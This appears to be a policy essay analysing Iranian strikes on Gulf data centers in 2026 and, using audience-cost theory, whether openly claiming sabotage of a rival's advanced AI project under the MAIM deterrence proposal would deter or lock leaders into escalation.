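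The March damage is the best established because Amazon described it before Iran claimed it. Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), first said that "objects" had caused a fire at a UAE site. On March 2 it attributed the damage to drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and Fortune (2026) reported that banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region.

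The IRGC claimed the Bahrain strike on March 4. According to Mail.ru, the IRGC said the center supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The Iranian news agency Fars gave a slightly different reason for the strike, which was to find out what role such centers played in that work. If so, Iran was not sure the site had any military importance. Amazon held American military contracts, but this does not show that military computing ran in the damaged buildings.

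On March 31, the IRGC followed these attacks with an explicit threat. It accused 18 companies, nearly all American, of helping to locate Iranians for assassination. It said it would hit one company facility "for every assassination in Iran", starting at 8 p.m. Tehran time the next day, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. It told employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometer to evacuate. Trump replied that the Iranians "don't have much left to threaten", as quoted in The Nation Thailand's *IRGC threatens US firms in the Middle East* (2026).

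Like the warnings of 2020 and 2025, this one might have saved lives. But it covered 18 companies across a whole region, and Iran promised to keep retaliating for as long as the assassinations continued, however many strikes it had already made.

Bahrain reported a fire at a company's facility on April 1. The Financial Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, said an Iranian strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations in Bahrain. According to Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026), the strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, a telecommunications company that manages Amazon systems. The next day, the IRGC said it had struck Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai. Its list of 18 companies had included Oracle but not Amazon. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres in Dubai* (2026) found no independent confirmation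 of either claim.

Dubai's government dismissed the Oracle claim as "fake news". A day later it admitted that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of the Oracle building, injuring nobody, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). Iran may have fired at the building and had its weapon shot down, or the debris may have come from an attack on something else. Neither explanation supports the claim that Iran successfully struck a data center.

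The July claim followed an American strike on Darkhovin, where Iran was building a nuclear power plant. The IRGC said it had responded by firing cruise missiles at Amazon's data center infrastructure in Bahrain, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. Mehr News, an Iranian agency, listed the attack as part of the 24th wave of an operation. Bahrain said it had intercepted Iranian attacks but, as The Jerusalem Post noted, did not specify what Iran had targeted or damaged.

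Two weeks later, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article republished by Egypt Independent, mentioned satellite images of extensive damage to the Bahrain site but did not say which attack had caused it. It also dated an earlier attack on the site to April 30, but this may be a mix-up, because Amazon posted a status update that day about damage in the UAE.

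By September, Iran's attacks as a whole had clearly done serious harm. Amazon said on September 15 that it could not restore data and services hosted at some of its sites in the two countries (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*). Cloud companies keep copies at several sites so that losing one does not matter, but this damage was more than the system was designed to withstand.

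### Who changed course

The April claims came six days before the ceasefire, but there is no public evidence that American leaders stopped the bombing because of the data centers. Iran was also attacking American bases, Gulf energy sites and shipping, any of which probably mattered more to Washington than a cloud company's losses.

The July attack is even harder to count as a success. The United States reportedly offered a ceasefire two days later, but Iran turned it down. CNN also reported that the United States had responded to Iran's strikes on data centers by attacking one in Iran.

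Companies changed their behavior, though not necessarily because the IRGC claimed an attack. Amazon told customers in March to move their data to other regions. The insurance broker Joe Macejak told CNN that some clients were reconsidering projects and that some insurers were uncomfortable with the risks. Drones had already damaged two sites in the UAE before the IRGC claimed any attack in Bahrain, and customers would have had to move their data out of a burned building whoever took responsibility.

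Claiming the strikes could have given companies another reason to stop working with the American military. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle belong to a $9 billion Pentagon cloud program. But coercion in Schelling's sense requires that the target be able to end the attacks by complying. The IRGC's condition in April was an end to the assassinations, and Amazon could not meet it because the American and Israeli governments decided whom to kill.

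In September, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the UAE was revising its AI data center plan after Iranian attacks. This is the clearest sign of a change in a host country's policy, though the revision may have been meant to protect the sites better rather than to build fewer. CNN had found in August that the Gulf states were still committed to AI. Iran had also fired thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE by then, so the UAE would have known its data centers were vulnerable even without an IRGC statement.

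The claims don't seem to have constrained Iran much either. It claimed two strikes the day after its April deadline, as audience cost theory predicts. But Amazon was not on the list of threatened companies, and Iran had already struck its sites a month earlier, so it might well have attacked them again without the threat. The Institute for the Study of War argued similarly in July that Iran was describing planned operations as retaliation. If so, the IRGC may have chosen the target first and then named Darkhovin as the reason.

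Iran also did not carry out a more ambitious threat. In a video that circulated in early April, an Iranian military spokesman said that if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, Iran would destroy energy and technology sites in the region that had American shareholders. The video showed Stargate UAE, a huge AI data center under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. When the United States struck the site of the unfinished Darkhovin power plant in July, the response Iran announced was another attack on Amazon in Bahrain. Iran could argue that an unfinished plant did not meet the condition, or that the April threat had lapsed with the ceasefire.

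These strikes are a poor guide to what would happen if a government attacked a rival's most advanced AI project in peacetime. Amazon's sites were commercial, and much of their work could move elsewhere. They were also in third countries, whose governments had their own reasons to hide the damage. Most importantly, Iran was already at war, so its claims carried little risk of starting one, and the American public already knew who the enemy was. A claim made in peacetime could have a much larger effect, so the apparent lack of effect here doesn't show that such a claim would be harmless or useless.

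### Claims that nobody can check

An unverified claim gives a leader another way to avoid the audience cost of breaking a vow. He can claim an attack he never carried out, the reverse of denying a real one, and this works if his public believes him.

In the island game, a weak leader would rather fight than back down once his audience cost reaches 1.02. Nobody could fake a war over an island, but a leader might fake a strike on a building if that was all he had vowed. If he has an even chance of being believed, lying halves his expected audience cost to 0.51, so he would rather lie than attack. His audience cost would have to reach 2.04 to make him carry out the vow. A rival that understands this should take his public threats less seriously.

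A leader who lies about an attack also has to consider what happens if he is caught. Hours after the missile attack in January 2020, the IRGC mistook a Ukrainian airliner for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. The government denied responsibility for three days, then admitted it, and Iranians protested. Its false claim that the missile attack had killed 80 Americans had no comparable consequences, probably because Iranians had no wreckage to look at and less reason to be angry.

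Lying to the public would help less with the powerful insiders Weeks describes, who in Iran include senior IRGC officers. They know whether Iran launched the missiles, so a false claim would not satisfy them if they wanted an American data center destroyed.

The evidence suggests that Iran exaggerated real attacks more than it invented them. The IRGC said in April that it had destroyed Amazon's center in Bahrain, and in July that it had destroyed the center's infrastructure. Unless the two claims referred to different buildings, the first can't have been fully true. The IRGC also said in April that Amazon was preparing to leave the region, but Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* noted that the IRGC gave no evidence.

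A careful observer would learn to believe part of each claim. When the IRGC names a site, there has usually been some damage at or near it, but the word "destroyed" is a poor guide to how much. Observers could therefore have doubted Iran's claims in July, when satellite images suggest it may have done serious damage, because anyone who remembered the Oracle building had good reason to wait for the images.

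Iran benefited when governments and companies withheld information about the strikes. In April, Bahrain would not name the company and Amazon declined to comment, so newspapers could check the IRGC's account only against the Financial Times's unnamed source. Dubai contradicted Iran but then had to correct its own denial. Prompt, accurate damage reports would have made it harder for Iran to exaggerate, but they would also have shown Iranian planners how well they had aimed.

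American officials could work out much of this from their own satellites and from Amazon, so they probably can't infer much from a false claim about whether Iran would carry out its next threat. Amazon's statement in March is better evidence of what Iran can do than anything the IRGC announced.

### Rezaei's threat

Iran made a new public threat in a CNN interview published on November 29. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would attack data centers that American companies were building in the region if Trump resumed military action. Three days earlier, Mehr had released an AI-generated video of drones attacking the headquarters of Amazon and Microsoft, according to The Daily Jagran's *Iran Threatens US-Linked AI Hubs In Middle East* (2026).

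Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, quotes Rezaei's prediction that the attacks would set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century". Iran could plausibly carry out the attacks. It has hit such targets before, and the six Gulf monarchies have about 115 existing data centers. The predicted crisis is much less believable. Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf* reports that analysts told CNN that large, sustained attacks could badly hurt the Gulf economies but would largely spare the American one.

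Rezaei may have weakened his threat by promising so much. If Iran damages two half-built data centers and American markets barely move, it will have kept its promise to attack but will look much less dangerous than he claimed. A narrower promise to disable particular sites would have been easier to believe and to keep.

The American public was also an odd audience for a threat against data centers. Some social media users jokingly offered Iran the data centers in their own towns, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026). Earlier that month, voters had favored restrictions on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. People who oppose a data center near their homes would not necessarily welcome a missile attack on one in Abu Dhabi, but a threat to data centers may frighten investors more than voters.

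Neither government softened its position in the days that followed. On December 1, Trump said the United States was not looking for an agreement "in any way, shape or form". Iran's parliament speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned the same day that if Iran couldn't export oil through the Persian Gulf, nobody else would, though he said Iran did not intend to strike first. IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* also reported that Qatar was still passing messages between the two sides. On December 3, Iran's armed forces chief threatened energy sites across the region if anyone attacked Iran's, and the American military said it had turned back 163 ships, according to Gulf News' *Trump says US ‘kicking the hell out of Iran’*.

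By then, the United States was still relying on the blockade rather than a new bombing campaign, so Rezaei's condition had not been met. This doesn't show that his threat worked, because Washington had moved towards economic pressure in August, well before he spoke, and Trump was publicly claiming that the blockade was succeeding.

Rezaei also said that Iran was prepared to break the blockade, which may be a riskier commitment because Iran doesn't have to wait for an American attack to act on it. An American military spokesman replied, "I like to see them try," as quoted in Gulf News' *US challenges Iran over Hormuz blockade*. Rezaei set no deadline, so Iran can put this off for some time, but every ship the Americans turn back reminds Iranians of the commitment.

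If the bombing resumes, Iran will have several public threats to choose from, against data centers, oil exports, energy sites and any place used to launch an attack. Carrying out one may be enough to satisfy people at home, so Rezaei's words don't commit Iran to hitting a data center in particular. Iran could also fire a few missiles at what is left of Amazon's site in Bahrain and announce that it had kept its word.

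## Openly claiming an attack on a rival's AI program

A peacetime attack on a rival's most advanced AI project has no known precedent, although Iran has struck commercial data centers. The debate about such attacks mostly concerns a single proposal.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they fear that a state with sole control of it could dominate every other state. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for such dominance, starting with espionage and covert interference and turning to open force if those failed. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

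Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to maim the other's AI projects to be "common knowledge", and they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate. But they note that some covert attacks would bring "minimal diplomatic fallout", an advantage the attacker would probably lose by claiming responsibility. These positions are compatible because governments can establish common knowledge in private talks. Audience costs, however, require a public that knows about the commitment.

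### What the rival learns from a silent attack

A silent attack may not deter the rival, because the rival may not realize that anyone attacked it. Complex software projects suffer setbacks anyway, so the rival's engineers may blame the damage on their own mistake. The attack then delays the rival without warning it of what will happen if it continues the program.

If the rival discovers the sabotage, it may not know who was responsible. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. The rival might then retaliate against the wrong government. Even if it identifies the attacker correctly, it may not know whether the project's size, its military funding or one particular experiment provoked the attack. The rival would have to do something different in each case to avoid another attack.

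The attacker could make clear who acted, why, and what would bring another strike by saying publicly, "We disabled this project because it was handing AI research over to AI, and we will strike again if that resumes." *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) lists clear communication and reassurance among the requirements of deterrence. The words "if that resumes" offer some reassurance because they imply that the strikes will stop if the research does.

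A public claim gives the same warning to other governments considering a similar project, and allies learn what they may have to defend. It also warns the private companies that build most advanced AI. Lonergan notes that a state may need to deter these companies rather than their governments. Their investors and engineers won't hear a message passed between foreign ministries.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics of MAIM that it doesn't depend on attribution. A government that expects someone to sabotage its project has a reason not to start, whoever the saboteur is. This is deterrence by denial, in which a state holds back because it expects to fail. In deterrence by punishment, a state holds back because it expects to suffer even if it succeeds. Attribution matters more for punishment, because a threat is hard to act on if nobody knows who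 made it.

The value of claiming an attack depends partly on how well sabotage works. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that favors an international halt to advanced AI development. Its essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that developers could usually recover from sabotage, so it would delay them without stopping them. In two tabletop exercises described in the essay, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed AI development on both sides but didn't stop it. This evidence is thin, as the essay acknowledges, but it suggests that an attacker may need to threaten punishment and therefore to identify itself.

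Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are very vulnerable because they depend on huge sites, fragile supply chains and companies with lax security. They count an attack as a success if it delays the rival or makes it divert money to protecting its project. If they are right, the attacker loses little by staying silent. But they add that when other communication fails, the attacker can use early sabotage to tell the rival it has crossed a line. This works only if the rival recognizes the sabotage and knows which line it crossed.

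### What a claim demands of each leader

When a state openly claims an attack, the rival's leaders have to respond in front of their own public. If they then stop the project, they appear to have obeyed the country that attacked them. Wildeford and Delaney expect American politicians to face this problem even without an attack, since opponents could portray talks under threat of sabotage as giving in to blackmail. In the survey experiments, appeals to a peaceful national identity reduced opposition to backing down, so China's leaders might find it somewhat easier to explain restraint. However, those experiments did not describe a foreign attack on Chinese soil.

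The risk of retaliation also depends on the method of attack. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that Jacob Stokes, a former American national security official, thinks a cyberattack on an AI project might not provoke large-scale retaliation, whereas bombing would carry the greatest risk of escalation. Claiming a cyberattack would probably make retaliation more likely, because the rival's government could no longer tell its public that a system had broken down. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. An American president who wanted to avoid doing so would find it easier if the damage could be explained as a malfunction than if a foreign leader had claimed the attack on television.

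The danger for the attacker is that its vow may outlast the reasons for making it. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that the threat comes from the gap between two countries' AI capabilities rather than from the level either has reached. Suppose the attacker closes the gap a year after its strike. The rival's project is then much less dangerous, but if the rival resumes the research, the attacker's leader still has to strike or explain why he isn't doing so.

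The second strike may also be harder than the first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. The rival will probably also protect the new project better than the old one. A leader who promised to repeat the attack may find that the same attack no longer works, and that only a much larger one would keep his promise.

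Other countries may not accept his reasons either. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training AI systems as normal and firing missiles at data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to see what superintelligence could do, after which a government could justify sabotage to its own public and to other countries. The first government to claim an attack would have to make that case before most of its audience had accepted it. Claiming the attack might speed up the change, or it might drive away allies the government would need for the next strike.

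### A condition nobody can check

A threat to strike again if a program resumes is a firm commitment only if people can tell whether it has resumed. Rebuilding a bombed missile plant is easy to see. A large AI data center is also easy to find, since it can draw hundreds of megawatts at a fixed address, as Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) describes. But the building may look much the same from outside whether its computers are being used to translate documents or to develop more advanced AI.

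The second of these is the red line that MAIM's defenders propose most often. They call it an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development by AI systems. MIRI objects that projects may approach this line gradually. AI already helps researchers, and each new system will help a little more, so a rival can take many small steps without ever clearly crossing the line. Capabilities can also improve after training in ways their developers did not foresee, and a foreign government has to judge all this from a distance.

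Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to MAIM, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that it requires states to watch each other's progress, which he thinks is harder than its proponents acknowledge. Barnett and Scher of MIRI also worry, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), that mutual threats of sabotage are stable only if rivals can see much of each other's projects. Security would have to keep terrorists from stealing the technology while still letting rival governments look in. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high.

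A more specific line would be easier to check, but it might prohibit the wrong thing. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers disagreed about whether red lines are a good policy. One participant said the more concrete a line becomes, the less it relates to the danger people fear. For example, a limit on data center size might forbid a harmless project and allow a dangerous one that needed fewer computers.

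Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line because most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear force to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They never said exactly how severe the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the power grid. Governments could begin with a vague line and clarify it through regular talks.

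This is a reasonable defense of deterrence in general, but it helps less with a public vow. If the power grid failed, everyone would know, and the only question would be whether the damage was bad enough to provoke a nuclear response. With an AI project, it may be unclear whether anything forbidden has happened. Also, American voters punished presidents less for abandoning a vague threat than a specific one, so a leader who keeps his condition vague gives up much of the credibility he hoped to gain by making the threat public. A binding threat needs a precise condition, and for AI it is hard to write one that is both observable and relevant.

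The talks might eventually solve this problem by producing inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because without inspections a state can't tell when a rival has crossed the line, so it can't credibly threaten to punish the rival and can't use that threat to get inspections.

The attacker could threaten to strike again if the rival refuses inspections, which everyone could observe, instead of tying the threat to what the rival's computers are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly treat a rival that protects its project and rejects transparency as having revealed its intentions. But a government may also refuse inspections to protect trade secrets, or because it doesn't want to admit foreign inspectors so soon after an attack. The attacker would then have committed itself to bombing a project that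 might be harmless.

### Striking on uncertain evidence

A hypothetical example shows how a vow can change what a leader does with weak evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival has resumed the forbidden research. The attacker's intelligence agency would report a resumption 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. If the agency reports one, the chance that the research has resumed is only about 31%, because it was unlikely to begin with, which leaves many more chances for a false alarm than for a correct report.

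Suppose also that striking a guilty project leaves the attacker 10 better off than doing nothing, and striking an innocent one leaves it 10 worse off. At a 31% chance of guilt, a strike loses 3.8 on average, so a leader who has promised nothing waits. A second, independent report would raise the chance to 64%, and he would then strike. But if he has made a public vow and the first report leaks, doing nothing might carry an audience cost of 4. He then strikes immediately because the expected loss from striking is smaller, even though there is a 69% chance that the project is innocent.

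The outcome could easily be the opposite if the report doesn't leak and only the intelligence agency knows that the research has resumed, because the leader can then ignore the report without anyone accusing him of breaking his word. India had similar freedom after the Red Fort explosion because it could decide whom to blame.

If an attacker vows to strike when a rival's AI program crosses a line the public can't observe, the vow may bind it too much or too little, depending on who gets the evidence. An opposition politician with a leaked report might force the government into a strike that its intelligence agency thought premature. The rival can't predict such leaks either, so it will have trouble judging how firmly the attacker is committed.

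### The island game with a bigger prize

The island game gives a rough idea of what lock-in could do when the prize is very valuable. Sawada and colleagues did not apply their model to AI, so this illustration is ours. The attacker plays the defender because it is protecting the existing balance of power. The rival becomes the challenger by resuming its project, and war means the attacker strikes again and the rival fights back.

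In the earlier example, the prize was worth anything from 0 to 1.5 to the challenger. Suppose an AI project could be worth anything up to 10 and everything else stays the same, including the even odds that the attacker is resolved.

| Value of the prize to the rival | Attacker's commitment | Chance the rival goes ahead | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | Only a resolved attacker will fight | 67% | 17% |
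| 0 to 1.5 | Both kinds are locked in | 33% | 33% |
| 0 to 10 | Only a resolved attacker will fight | 95% | 45% |
| 0 to 10 | Both kinds are locked in | 90% | 90% |

A rival that is sure of a fight still goes ahead if it values the prize at more than 1, which is now true nine times in ten. Lock-in therefore reduces the chance of a challenge only from 95% to 90%, but it doubles the chance of war from 45% to 90%.

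A weak attacker would not choose to be locked in, because its average payoff would be about −0.84, compared with 0 if it let the project go ahead. One time in ten it would preserve the balance of power and gain 0.8, and the other nine times it would fight at a loss of 1.02. It would be locked in only if its claim bound it more tightly than it had intended. This is a real danger with AI, because a leader who attacks another country in peacetime will want to tell voters that their survival was at risk, and he can hardly tell them later that it doesn't matter if the project starts again.

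An attacker with a high enough stake doesn't need audience costs to make its threat credible. With a 60% chance of winning and a war cost of 1.5, it prefers fighting to conceding whenever its stake is above 2.5. If survival is at risk, as *Superintelligence Strategy* argues in proposing MAIM, most attackers would have a stake above 2.5 and would strike again whether or not they had promised to.

Such an attacker may still want to prove its resolve, and with this prize it could do so easily. A weak attacker that bluffed would gain 0.8 one time in ten and incur the audience cost the other nine times, so an audience cost of about 0.09 is enough to discourage bluffing. The rival could then believe any vow that carried at least this cost, but it would usually go ahead anyway.

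The attacker would do better by making the threatened strike more effective. If its chance of winning rose from 60% to 90%, the certainty of a fight would deter 40% of rivals instead of 10%. If instead the war's harm to the rival rose from 0.4 to 2, that certainty would deter half of them. This supports MIRI's worry that an attacker that can't reliably stop a project would have to threaten wider punishment, which is more dangerous.

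The cost of war is probably the least realistic number here, because it is small compared with the prize and the most likely targets of such an attack have nuclear weapons. If war cost each side 4, a rival sure of a fight would have nothing to gain, since the expected value of fighting for even a prize of 10 would be 0.4 × 10 − 4 = 0. But the resolved attacker, with a stake of 3, would lose 2.2 by fighting, so it would strike again only if backing down carried an audience cost of at least that much.

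Between nuclear powers, a public claim might make an attacker willing to fight a war it would otherwise avoid, but only if the audience cost were much larger than in the original game. The rival would also have to recognize that cost, because a rival that mistook the vow for a bluff would start a much worse war.

### Do audience costs matter at these stakes?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the related problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that audience costs could be large enough to do this. They are concerned about a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get one's way over all other states indefinitely. They are not sure AI could provide this, but they think fear of it might lead other governments to attack first.

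A president could publicly promise restraint and incur an audience cost if he broke his word. Patell and Guest think this would probably not be enough. That audience cost would have to exceed whatever an aggressive government expected to gain from dominating its rivals. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest call this general difficulty the power shift problem, because a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a government that has become far more powerful.

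They don't think the cost would be zero, since a country might still prefer being admired to ruling by force. They cite a survey experiment by Takei which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. They also raise the problem of type shift. Leaders and their aims change, so a president's sincere promise may be worthless under his successor.

Patell and Guest say they are studying assurances rather than threats, and much of their argument doesn't apply to the attacker's threat. The gains from dominance tempt a leader to break a promise of restraint, so higher stakes make the promise less credible. A leader who threatened to strike is tempted to back down by the danger of war, but higher stakes give him more reason to carry out the threat if he thinks the rival's project could lead to his country's defeat.

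A threat to strike again also differs from a promise of restraint in its timing. The attacker would have to decide whether to carry out the threat before anyone had a decisive advantage, while its leader still needed voters and allies. The survey evidence of audience costs is also clearer for threats. Audience costs could therefore matter more for the threat than for the promise, even if they are small compared with the prize. The type shift problem applies to both, because a new leader may feel little obligation to keep a predecessor's vow.

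But a conditional threat also includes a promise that the attacker will leave the rival alone if the research stays stopped. If the rival stops while the attacker continues its own AI program, the rival may soon face the kind of domination that MAIM was supposed to prevent. Any public promise not to exploit this advantage would have the problems that Patell and Guest describe. The rival might therefore believe the threat and still refuse to comply because it doesn't believe the promise.

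The attacker has a similar problem if the rival agrees to stop, because the rival could gain enormously by secretly breaking its promise. The rival's leaders may face no audience cost for cheating, since their own public might be delighted that they had defied the attacker. The attacker therefore has good reason to suspect cheating even when there is none, and it has publicly committed itself to acting on that suspicion.

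### Ways to limit lock-in

A leader who claims an attack can limit what he commits himself to. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting American AI, recommends being clear in public about red lines while keeping the possible responses secret. A leader who followed this advice when claiming an attack would say "we will respond if this resumes" instead of "we will strike again". He could then respond with sanctions or further sabotage without breaking his word, though the rival would have less reason to fear another attack.

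A leader can also narrow the reason he gives for an attack, for instance by naming one facility and one kind of research instead of saying that his country can't tolerate a rival superintelligence. A narrow reason works best when people can observe what it refers to. MIRI suggests drawing lines much earlier, such as at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Governments could monitor these more easily, but MIRI accepts that such limits would delay some of the benefits of AI.

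A stated end point would also help, as it did for India in 2016. The attacker could also give the condition an expiry date, such as by promising to review it after two years. A rival might wait out the two years, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM aims only to delay dangerous projects for some years while states arrange something more stable. If the attacker wants only delay, it loses little by letting the vow expire, and its leader won't have to enforce it after the technology has changed.

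Private contact alongside the claim can help both leaders. The attacker can explain its evidence and which activities it would accept, without having to defend every detail in public. The rival can offer a concession and arrange to present it as its own decision. Patell and Guest regard private assurances as cheap talk when so much is at stake, but they think regular diplomacy lets governments negotiate stronger commitments and find out whether the other side believes them. Diplomacy can also show whether a government's aims are changing.

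The attacker could also admit responsibility to the rival's government privately, without telling the public. The rival would learn as much as from a public claim, and its leaders could give in without the public knowing, as in Kurizaki's model of private threats. The attacker could tell its allies privately too. The attacker would lose the audience cost, but in the original version of the AI example that cost did little to deter the rival, and an attacker with enough at stake would not need it.

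A private message wouldn't warn companies or other governments that might start similar projects. The rival could also publish the message, though its leaders would then have to explain how they planned to respond to the attack. Private messages also suit sabotage much better than bombing, because residents would notice a destroyed data center and ask their government who did it.
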